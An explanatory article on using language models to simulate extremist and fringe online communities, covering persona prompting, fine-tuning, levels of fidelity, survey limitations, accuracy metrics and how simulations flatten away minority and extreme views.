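# How faithfully language models simulate extremist and fringe communities, and whether they should

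## What does it mean to simulate an extremist or fringe community?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Researchers, police forces and companies use such models to imitate groups of people. They give the model a description of a group, or samples of its members' writing, and the model produces the answers, posts or replies that members might write. Simulating extremist and fringe communities is attractive because their real members are hard to reach.

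Suppose a researcher wants to know how a hostile forum would react to a quarantine, a moderation rule that keeps the forum open but removes it from search and recommendations and puts a warning in front of it. The forum resembles r/Braincels, a section of Reddit where "incels" (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) gathered until Reddit banned it in October 2019. The researcher could try to ask the members, but Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying the Extremes* that ethical and logistical obstacles make surveys and laboratory studies of such groups difficult, and that much research rests on small, unrepresentative samples. The site could impose the quarantine and observe the reaction, but nobody could rerun that experiment. So the researcher writes two hundred short descriptions of forum members, gives them to a language model one at a time, and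 asks what each member would do. The answers are fluent and suitably bitter, but the researcher has no obvious way to tell whether they are right.

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built a tool that takes a planned forum's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, and generates a thousand members with their posts and replies. A designer can then add a rule and see how the conversation changes. Participants who saw a real and a generated conversation side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 41% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The conversations came from 50 Reddit forums that Park and colleagues had not chosen for being fringe. They say the tool is meant to show designers possibilities they might miss, not to predict what will happen. COSMOS, a simulator from *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*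 (2025), comes closer to forecasting because it runs the same simulated users with and without moderation and compares the results.

Simulations of a few real forums can be compared with records of what happened there. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, found that activity in a support forum for people leaving fringe movements rose after Reddit banned two hostile forums, but they saw little sign of an increase after quarantines. A simulation that did not reproduce this difference would be of little use to the researcher, however real its members sounded.

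### Extremist and fringe

An extremist community is a group whose shared beliefs justify hostility or violence towards outsiders. A fringe community is a small group whose beliefs or norms most of society rejects, whether or not it is hostile. Many incel forums are both. Pro-anorexia circles, which treat self-starvation as an achievement, are fringe, but their beliefs do not justify harming outsiders. The same is true of most people who think aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme.

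A group can also be extremist without being fringe. *The Social Construction of Extremism* (Berger, 2024) gives the example of the Nazi Party, which had the support of less than 3% of German voters in 1924 and 39% by 1933. Defining extremism as distance from the mainstream would absurdly imply that the party became less extremist as it gained voters. Berger instead defines extremism as the belief that the in-group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide. In an example from Berger's earlier book *Extremism* (2018), disapproving of a religion's tenets is not extremist, but demanding the arrest or deportation of all its followers is.

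There is no consensus on what counts as "extremist" or "fringe". Berger sorts existing definitions of extremism into five types, some of which rest on tactics or on opposition to the state. The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) covers promoting or advancing an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance with certain aims, such as destroying other people's rights, and explicitly excludes merely holding a belief. Somebody who reads a neo-Nazi forum, agrees with it and never posts could be an extremist under Berger's definition but not under the UK government's. In the United States, the dispute is about whole movements. Melinda Haas, in an article that Techdirt republished in July 2026, describes a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters based on a presidential directive. "Fringe" is also a judgement. *Stranger Danger!* (2023), a study of how fringe forums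 recruit, applies the label to r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, who had already served a term as president by then.

The outcome of these disputes determines whom a simulation should resemble. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, objected to the British definition, arguing that threats now come more from shapeless online networks than from groups with a membership. Such networks have no membership list, so researchers have to decide who counts. Russo and colleagues counted people who had written more than five posts or comments, which is a sensible rule but leaves out everyone who only reads.

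### How a model comes to speak for a group

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home".

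The probabilities come from training. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to favour answers that human raters prefer. These rounds include safety training, which makes the model refuse or soften harmful content and so makes it harder to simulate an extremist realistically.

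There are three ways to make such a model speak for a group. The simplest is to give it a persona, which is a description in the prompt of the person it should answer as. The description may be one line naming the group or a page of biography. The rest has to come from the model's training data, which for a notorious group probably includes a lot of writing by journalists, opponents and researchers as well as by members.

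Including a community's real posts in the prompt gives the model first-hand examples to continue, with slang, grievances and running jokes that no outsider's description would contain. But a prompt has a maximum length, so somebody has to choose which posts to include. If they choose the most popular or most shocking ones, the simulated forum will be made up of the community's loudest members.

Both of these methods are forms of conditioning, which means steering a model through its prompt without changing the model. The third method, fine-tuning, changes the model by continuing its training on a chosen body of text, here the community's own posts, until it writes like the community by default. Fine-tuning can use far more text than a prompt can hold. It also leaves the researcher with a model that may produce extremist text for anyone who has a copy.

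Whatever the method, the researcher can ask the model to speak as a member ("The site has quarantined your forum. What do you do?") or to predict what members would do ("What share of this forum's members would leave?"). Speaking as a member produces one invented person's reply, so the researcher must collect and count many of them. Prediction gives an estimate directly, in the voice of an outside observer. The two approaches often give different answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found in *Speak vs. Know* that on 37% of the questions in a large international survey, the answer a model was most likely to give for a group differed from the one it ranked first when it wrote out percentages. Those groups were national populations, so the figure is only suggestive for fringe communities. A moderation team that wants a forecast may need only the estimate, but someone training staff to talk to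 members needs convincing replies in a member's voice, which a model that estimates well may not produce.

### Levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real group on a stated measure. The words "on a stated measure" matter, because a simulation can be right or wrong at several levels:

- the group's average answer;
- the spread of answers within the group;
- the answers of particular individuals;
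- reactions to an event, such as a ban or an attack;
- the interaction between members, including who follows whom and what spreads.

Each level needs its own ground truth, meaning data from real people against which to check the simulation.

A community's average opinion may not match the opinion of any member. For example, a hypothetical forum has five veterans and five newcomers, who rate how strongly they object to a rule against insults on a scale from 1 to 5. Every veteran answers 5 and every newcomer answers 1, so the average is 3.

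A first simulation has all ten members answer 3. The average is correct, but the simulation wrongly depicts the forum as mildly annoyed. This error is flattening, in which simulated members differ from one another less than real members do. If all ten had answered 5, the error would be exaggeration, in which simulated members show a group's typical traits more strongly or more often than real members do. A second simulation produces five 5s and five 1s but gives the 5s to the newcomers. The average and spread are both right, but a moderator who relied on this simulation would try to placate the wrong people.

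A third simulation gets all ten answers right, but when the rule comes into force, the real veterans leave for another site while the simulated ones stay and complain. A person's opinion of a rule does not determine what they will do about it. Suppose the researcher fixes this too, so that each simulated member, questioned alone, reacts as the real one would. The real newcomers had no plans to leave, but a week later they find the threads empty and follow the veterans. The simulated newcomers stay because they never see an empty thread. To capture this effect, the researcher needs an agent simulation, in which many model-driven personas interact in an artificial social network, though this adds new sources of error.

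The levels do not strictly build on one another. Ten correct individual answers guarantee the right average and spread, but a simulation may start from the wrong opinions and still shift in the right direction when a rule changes, which is enough for some purposes. A good average does not show that a simulation is right at the higher levels. Modellers have long called part of this problem equifinality: quite different rules of individual behaviour can produce the same pattern in the group. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) applies this idea to language models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports that most of the 21 simulation studies it reviewed checked the average and fewer checked the spread.

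### Where the idea came from

The idea that a model could stand in for a sample of people took hold with a paper by Argyle and colleagues. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, each belonging to some part of the population, and that the right prompt could select among them. Most researchers at the time treated bias in a model as a single defect, a general lean in one direction. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of ideas and attitudes in real groups.

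"Out of One, Many" tested whether GPT-3 could answer surveys as real people would. It turned the answers of thousands of participants in American surveys into short first-person backstories, then had GPT-3 complete the survey as each person. The paper called the result a "silicon sample", meaning a simulated survey. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had written. In another test, GPT-3 chose how each simulated person voted in three presidential elections. For 2016, Donald Trump received 43.2% of the two-party vote among the simulated voters and 47.7% among the real respondents.

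Agreement varied widely across groups. The simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time among strong partisans, but only 53% of the time among pure independents in 2020, which is little better than chance. A strong Republican's vote is very nearly part of the description, so the 97% figure does not show that extremists, who also hold strong views, would be easy to simulate. The hard part is predicting what the description leaves open, such as whether an incel would leave a quarantined forum. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to reproduce individuals, and they limited their conclusions to American politics. Their method also takes its backstories from a nationally representative survey, and no representative survey of r/Braincels exists.

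Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more broadly and harshly in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, they compared the distribution of answers from nine models with those of Americans as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. With no persona in the prompt, each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any of the models did. Training on human feedback tended to make the mismatch worse. One model trained this way, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that it came close to embodying caricatures of liberal groups, since it reproduced their most common opinion without the disagreement among them.

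They then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Each prompt identified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and they kept whichever worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but the gain was modest and about the same for every group, so the groups that a model had represented badly were still represented worse than the others.

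The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues looked mainly at votes and partisan stereotypes, which depend largely on party identity, and used a model that had not been trained on human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues asked about topics from guns to personal relationships and scored the full distribution of answers. Both used models that are now several generations old, and neither studied a fringe community. The closest of the 60 groups was probably Americans who call themselves very conservative, a category that includes millions of ordinary voters.

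## How can accuracy be checked when real members are few and hard to reach?

Santurkar and colleagues could compare models with 60 groups of Americans because pollsters had already put the same questions to thousands of people. Hardly any fringe community has comparable survey data. Members are rare, so an ordinary survey reaches only a handful of them. Some hide their views, some distrust researchers and refuse to take part, and some answer as a joke.

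### Why surveys struggle with small groups

Suppose a fringe community makes up 2% of the population, which would be large for such a group. A random survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 members. If half of them say they would leave a quarantined forum, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 22 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, so a simulation that predicted 35% and one that predicted 65% would both be consistent with the survey. Cutting the margin to 5 points would require about 384 members, and therefore a survey of about 19,200 people.

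Even large surveys reach few people who hold fringe views. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, which reports on a national survey about political violence in the United States, warns that its subgroup breakdowns are often based on fewer than 100 answers and that some important views had the support of less than 5% of respondents.

The 980 people outside the community cause a different problem. If 1% of them tick the membership box by mistake or for fun, they add about 10 false members to the 20 real ones, so a third of the apparent members are false. Suppose 16 of the 20 real members would leave the forum, and the 10 false ones choose at random between leaving and staying. The survey would show about 21 out of 30 leaving, or 70%, when the true figure is 80%, and a perfect simulation would look ten points wrong. A bigger survey does not help, because 19,200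 respondents would include 384 real members and 188 false ones, which is still about a third false. The error is serious only because the group is small. If the community made up 20% of the population, the same 1% would add 8 false members to 200 real ones.

### Careless and joking respondents

In an online poll in December 2023, 20% of American respondents under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how the result made international news. In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked a random sample of 5,140 adults the same question, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. The December poll was "opt-in", meaning that it recruited people through channels such as online advertising. Some people who join such polls rush through the questions to collect a reward. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew,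 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Researchers have argued most about support for political violence, which published studies had estimated at 8% to 40% of Americans. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four survey experiments and found a median of 2.9%, compared with 18.5% for the existing estimates. Researchers usually asked how justified violence was and offered five answers, four of which (from "a little" to "a great deal") counted as support, so anyone answering at random would count as a supporter 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 31% of respondents could not name the state where a news story they had just read took place. If all of them had answered at random and nobody in the country supported violence, the usual question would still have shown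 24.8% support (0.31 × 0.8).

Inattentive respondents answered differently. Among people who read about a driver accused of hitting political opponents with a car, 38% of those who failed the attention test called the attack justified, against 12% of those who passed. Trolls, whom Westwood and colleagues identified with a question about shark bites, made up only 2.7% of one sample, so careless answers distorted the results more than joking ones. Carelessness also distorted the picture of who supports violence. Support rose by 82 percentage points between the least and the most aggressive personalities when all respondents were asked the usual question, but by only 20 when the question was more precise and only attentive respondents were counted. Anyone who wrote personas from the first figure would exaggerate the link between aggression and support for violence in the simulation.

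Kalmoe and Mason (2022), whose question is the one usually used, objected in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They replied that their book had already found violent views to be rare on most questions, and that support ranged from 1% to 80% depending on what was asked (the 80% approved of the violence of the American Revolution). They also argued that aggressive people are more likely to miss a small detail in a story and to endorse violence sincerely, so an attention test may exclude real supporters.

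Westwood and colleagues had partly allowed for this. When they assumed that inattentive respondents could hold any view, the 95% interval for support for a political murder ran from about 1% to 25%. Under narrower assumptions, which they still considered generous, support was at most 6.86%. This is good evidence that support for violence is not widespread. It is less useful to someone simulating extremists, who needs to know what the few supporters are like and may have filtered some of them out. Estimates of the level of support still differ. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (November 2025) described a survey in which an AI system asked follow-up questions. The survey found far fewer people endorsing violence than recent polls had, including one in which 24% saw some instances where violence is justified.

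### Measuring the match

Even if the researcher obtains reliable answers, how accurate a simulation seems can depend on the measure. Suppose ten members of a forum rate how justified violence against outsiders is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Eight answer 1 and two answer 5. In simulation A, two members answer 1 and eight answer 2. In simulation B, everyone answers 1. Simulation C has eight 1s and two 5s, as in reality, but assigns the 5s to the wrong members.

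| Simulation | Difference of means | Ratio of variances | Jensen-Shannon distance | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two 1s, eight 2s | 0 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 20% |
| B: ten 1s | −0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 80% |
| C: eight 1s, two 5s, wrong members | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The difference of means is the simulated average minus the real one. The ratio of variances is the simulated variance (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the real variance, and a value below 1 indicates flattening. Individual agreement is the share of members whose simulated answer matches their real one. The 20% for A assumes that both members given a simulated answer of 1 really answered 1.

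Jensen-Shannon distance compares whole distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Call the real distribution P, the simulated one Q and their average M. The distance is √(½D(P, M) + ½D(Q, M)), where D(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all possible answers, and p and m are each answer's shares in P and M. For simulation A, M is 50% ones, 40% twos and 10% fives. D is 0.74 for the real answers and 0.54 for the simulated ones. Their average is 0.64, so the distance is √0.64, or 0.80.

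Simulation A matches the real mean exactly but has no supporters of violence. B has none either, yet it has the best individual agreement of the three. A moderator would learn only from C that a fifth of the forum approves of violence, but a ranking by individual agreement would put C behind B. Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers, so replacing a 1 with a 2 counts as much as replacing it with a 5. The Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used, accounts for how far answers would have to move along the scale. Where a minority view matters, it is safest to report its share directly. Here that share is 20% in reality and zero in A and B.

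In practice too, a simulation can do well on one measure and badly on another, at least for ordinary populations. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) simulated 2,012 participants in the World Values Survey and got moderately accurate averages, but each simulated person's pattern of answers overlapped with the real person's only about 40% of the time. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study of 340 respondents, prompts that improved individual agreement could make the distribution of answers less accurate. A simulation may also get the totals right for each question but miss how answers to different questions are related, which *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests separately. A simulated extremist community, for example, could have the right number of antisemites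 and the right number of supporters of violence, but the wrong number of people who are both.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that the accurate averages in its European data came mainly from naming the country in the prompt, and that personal details added little. If the label "incel" works the same way, the two hundred personas in the researcher's simulated forum may all express the same stereotype.

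Even a perfect simulation would not match individuals' answers 100% of the time, because people do not always give the same answer twice. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used interviews to simulate 1,052 Americans. The simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the simulations' raw agreement would be 68%. Researchers cannot measure this limit for a forum whose members will not take even one survey, because it requires surveying the same people twice.

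### What can replace a survey?

Archived posts can substitute for access to real members because they are plentiful and in the members' own words, but they over-represent the most active members. If ten members of a forum write 90 posts each and another ninety write one each, the ten account for 91% of the posts, and a simulation that matched the archive perfectly would mostly reflect those ten people. Giving each member equal weight helps, but some methods need many posts per person. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, imitated people discussing politics on X and kept only the most active users, because the model needed examples of each one's writing.

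People also write posts for an audience, so a member may exaggerate to impress the others or tone down a threat to avoid a ban. Public posts are still the right ground truth for a moderator who wants to know what the forum will look like under a new rule. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) applies such a test by comparing predicted comments with those the same users wrote. Posts are poor evidence of how many members privately believe in violence, and an honest survey would be better. Neither posts nor surveys show what people will do, and *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* cautions that even respondents who say they are willing to commit violence will not necessarily do so.

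A model may also have seen the archive in training, since posts from a forum as old as r/Braincels, and academic papers about them, could be in any recent model's training data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a close match on material the model has already seen overstates how well it will do on new material.

Researchers often use a classifier, a program that labels text, to compare large numbers of posts. Münker and colleagues compared real and generated posts on labels such as topic, emotion and hate. But two sets of posts can contain equal amounts of hate and still differ in its targets or reasons, and a classifier that cannot recognize a forum's slang will miss some of the hate. False positives are also a problem when the content is rare. If 2% of posts call for violence and the classifier catches them all but wrongly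 flags 1% of the rest, about a third of the flagged posts are harmless. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the classifier makes more errors on one of the groups being compared.

Human raters can judge things that a classifier cannot, such as whether a joke is one the forum would make. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 agent simulations and found that the expert raters were often the researchers themselves, while other studies hired crowd-workers. Untrained raters have trouble even telling generated text from human text. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of demographic groups in which models' answers resembled what outsiders expected of a group more than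 what its members said. Raters who share those expectations would find such answers convincing, and almost every rater available for a fringe community is an outsider.

Some studies use a language model to judge the simulation. This is inexpensive, but Larooij and Törnberg point out that it is circular, since models tend to rate their own output too highly and may make the same errors as the simulation. Researchers can also give the simulation a standard psychological test, such as an eating-disorder questionnaire, but they still need real members' answers to know what score to expect.

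### Simple baselines

In the worked example, a program that prints "1" for every member reaches 80% individual agreement without any language model, so a simulation that scored 75% would be less accurate than that program. A fair baseline might be the general public's answers, the group's answers from an earlier year or, for a new rule, the forecast that nothing will change. For the spread of hateful content, it can be a few fixed rules. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that much of the literature relies on a few selected transcripts, with little comparison against baselines or reporting of how results vary between runs.

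Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments, depending on the model, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A program that always predicted an effect would have reproduced every real one, so the 81% is weak evidence that a model can tell a real effect from no effect. Similarly, a simulated forum that reacted strongly to every intervention could match the rise in activity that Russo and colleagues found after bans and still be wrong about quarantines.

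### Is validation the central problem?

Of the 35 simulations Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 22 relied mainly on somebody's judgement that the results looked believable, including 15 that had no other support. Most of the studies ran the simulation once. They attribute this only partly to carelessness. Older agent simulations used programmed rules instead of a language model. Researchers could fit them closely to data, or keep them so simple that anyone could see why an outcome occurred. Simulations made of language models are too opaque to explain outcomes in this way and, so far, too hard to check for a close fit to data. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the best use of these simulations may be prototyping ideas.

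Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the obstacles can be overcome and recommend cautious use now in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. Their strongest evidence is a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. The result is impressive, but it covers the population researchers know best, and Anthis and colleagues list generalisation to other populations as an unsolved challenge.

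*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that the standard should depend on the purpose. Believable output may be enough for brainstorming, but forecasting an untried situation requires reason to think that the simulation works the way the real community does. By this standard, believable simulated members are enough for a designer looking for loopholes in a draft rule, but not for a moderator deciding whether to quarantine a forum. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) finds no consensus yet on how to validate simulations, and calls for shared benchmarks and open data.

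Hullman and colleagues favour calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose 2,000 simulated members average 3.4 on a five-point question. The researcher surveys 50 real members, simulates those same 50, and finds the simulated answers 0.4 too high on average. The calibrated estimate is 3.0. If the simulation's errors vary less from person to person than the real answers do, this estimate is more precise than one from the 50 alone. For ordinary populations, this is the most convincing reply to Larooij and Törnberg, because it does not depend on the simulation being accurate. However, the 50 must be representative, and members of a hostile forum who agree to talk to a researcher probably are not.

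Researchers can check a simulation without any real members by changing the format of the personas and seeing whether the results change. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate, and changed only the layout of the persona, for example from a paragraph to a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate moved by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. If rewriting the personas of two hundred simulated forum members as bullet points changes how many of them leave after a quarantine, the researcher can discard the forecast, though a forecast that stays the same may still be wrong.

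## Do simulated surveys capture small and extreme groups?

A national survey reaches too few members of any one fringe community to describe it, but it reaches some people with extreme opinions. Researchers can therefore check whether a simulated version of the survey also includes such people. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 allow this check for national populations, demographic groups and supporters of political parties. None of them sampled a fringe community, so applying their findings to one requires extrapolation.

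### Nobody approves of violence

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, to answer 27 questions as each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. Each persona listed 14 facts, such as age, job, religion and ethnicity, and the model answered 30 times per person. The study compared sending the questions in small batches, repeating the persona each time (the slow method), with sending the whole questionnaire at once (the fast method). The fast method cost half as much and was at least as accurate overall, but with both methods the simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question. Their standard deviation averaged 24% of the real one with the slow method and 23% with the fast one.

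Nineteen of the questions asked how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For terrorism, political violence and violence against other people, all 60,360 simulated answers to each question were "never".

At least 6% of the real respondents chose a number above 1 for terrorism, and at least 13% did for political violence. These minimums follow from the published averages and standard deviations. If the average answer is m points above 1 and the standard deviation is s, the share who chose a number above 1 must be at least m² ÷ (m² + s²). For terrorism, m was 0.29 and s was 1.12. Some of these people may have answered carelessly, although the survey's interviewers mostly visit people at home, where it is harder to rush. Many probably chose 2 or 3, which hardly makes them extremists. But no simulated respondent chose a number above 1, so the simulation left out any sincere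 supporters of violence.

The model did much better on homosexuality, where the slow method kept 70% of the real spread. The study suggests that the model had learned that this is the one moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided. Even so, the simulated average was 5.1, while the real one was 3.4.

*Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) found similar errors with an older model, GPT-4o. Its simulated Americans all said that theft and bribery were never justifiable. Its simulated Chinese respondents rated homosexuality 5.7 out of 10 on average, while real respondents rated it 2.3. If a simulated hostile forum had the same faults, its members would be too similar to one another and too tolerant.

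### What flattening does to the tails

Extreme opinions lie in the tails of a distribution, the thin ends far from the average, and flattening distorts the tails most. Suppose hostility towards some out-group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and "extreme" means more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of people are then extreme. Suppose also that the simulation produces a bell curve with the right mean but only 24% of the real standard deviation. The same cut-off is now 2 ÷ 0.24, or about 8.3, simulated standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one simulated person in ten quadrillion would be beyond it.

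| Share of real standard deviation kept | Distance to the cut-off, in simulated standard deviations | Extreme people per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2,275 |
| 85% | 2.4 | 930 |
| 67% | 3.0 | 140 |
| 49% | 4.1 | 2 |
| 24% | 8.3 | 0 |

The Singapore study sometimes describes its 24% as a share of the variance, although its tables compare standard deviations. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if 24% of the variance had survived, the simulation would have kept √0.24, or 49%, of the standard deviation. Still only about 2 in 100,000 simulated people would be extreme. Even a simulation that keeps 85% of the standard deviation loses more than half of the extreme people.

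Most people asked about violence say "never", and a few are scattered above them. The table assumes a bell curve, so it illustrates the problem and does not predict a number. The calculation also assumes that the simulated mean is right. In Singapore the simulated means were off by about 0.4 real standard deviations on average. If the mean were off by that much towards the extreme, the cut-off would be 1.6 ÷ 0.24, or 6.7, simulated standard deviations away, and a sample of any practical size would still contain nobody beyond it.

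This is a problem for anyone who simulates a whole population and hopes some extremists will appear in it. The researcher with the incel forum would instead mention the forum in every persona, which should move the simulated mean towards the forum's real mean. But flattening can still remove minorities within the forum, such as the few members who would approve of an attack or the few who would object to one.

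### Groups in which everyone agrees

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for this problem inside demographic groups. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous "they" of "they say".) They divided the respondents to a 2020 American election survey into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, then asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 for each group's views on abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used the probability that the model gave to each option instead of counting sampled answers, so the results do not depend on random variation in sampling.

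On abortion, 40% of the real groups were nearly unanimous, meaning that more than 95% of their members chose the same answer, compared with 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama. On immigration, 30% of the real groups were nearly unanimous, compared with close to 100% of the groups simulated by the three largest models. The two smaller Llamas were near the real figure on abortion, at 40% and 30%, but their answers were still less varied overall than the survey's.

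The unanimity figures for the real groups are probably too high. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, and a group with one respondent is unanimous by definition. With more respondents in each group, fewer real groups would be unanimous and the models would look worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models are so uniform because training rewards them for being right rather than representative. Suppose 60% of a forum's members hold view A and 40% hold view B. Someone who guesses A for every member is right 60% of the time. Guessing A for a random 60% and B for the rest reproduces the forum's split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Li and colleagues prove that always guessing the most common view gives the most correct guesses, however many views there are.

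The proof is sound, but it applies only if training scores a model by the number of correct guesses. Basic language model training instead uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Under that score, the best strategy is to give A 60% and B 40%. The explanation better fits later training, in which models learn to give answers that people prefer. Santurkar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model that put more than 99% of its probability on one answer had received such training.

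The models' answers were also inconsistent. When the persona gave only sex, or sex with race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. About half of real respondents said the same. When Li and colleagues added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. This cannot happen in a real survey, where dividing the same people into smaller groups does not change the total. In a simulated forum, the majority view might depend on how many facts the researcher puts in each persona.

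Li and colleagues offer combining many detailed personas as a partial remedy, because it sometimes produced more varied answers than a single question about a broad group. But the variety comes from differences between subgroups, each of which may still be nearly unanimous. The method would not help with a forum whose members disagree despite having similar backgrounds.

### Simulated people who resemble nobody

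A simulation can match the spread of answers to every question and still get wrong how individual people combine those answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* tested for this with six models and 100 questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and a 2024 election study. It introduced two measures that compare complete sets of answers.

The respondent coverage gap measures how well the simulation covers the real people. Each real respondent is matched to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers, and the distance between them is their average difference per question. The gap is the 95th percentile of these distances, meaning the distance within which 95% of real respondents have a match, divided by the same figure for matches among the real respondents. Suppose 95% of a forum's members have another member within a distance of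 0.20, but 95% have a simulated match only within 0.26. The gap is then 0.26 ÷ 0.20, or 1.3. A second sample of real people scored 1.00, while the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37.

The off-support ratio instead starts from each simulated respondent and divides the distance to the nearest real one by the same figure as before. A ratio above 1 means that some simulated people are unusually far from any real person. GPT-5.4 nano, gpt-oss and Qwen 3.5 had ratios from 1.14 to 1.21 on the election study. In a simulated forum, this error would create members unlike any real ones. A ratio below 1 combined with a coverage gap above 1 means that the simulated people cluster around typical respondents and miss the unusual ones, as happened with Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 on both surveys. A forum simulated this way would leave out real members with unusual views.

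In the main tests, every language model did worse than a program that was given the real totals for each question and drew each answer independently at random. That program scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, where lower is better. A statistical model that also used the relationships between pairs of answers scored 1.04 and 1.09. Correcting the language models' totals to match the real ones improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.23, which was better than the random program but still worse than the statistical model. This correction can't be made for a fringe forum because nobody has the real totals.

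Simulating more respondents reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones to reach 1.

Because the coverage gap uses the 95th percentile, it doesn't measure how far the simulation is from the 5% of people it matches worst. If a fringe community made up 2% of the population and the simulation left it out, the score would hardly change. All the groups in the study also had at least 100 real respondents, so the study didn't test groups with fewer. To test a simulation of extremists, a researcher would have to calculate the gap within the extremist community or examine the 5% that the measure excludes.

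### Do more detailed personas help?

Adding demographic facts does not seem to make simulated answers much more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) put 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey to two small models, with and without a persona of up to eight attributes. With the persona, the share of answers that exactly matched those of real respondents went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant, and random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

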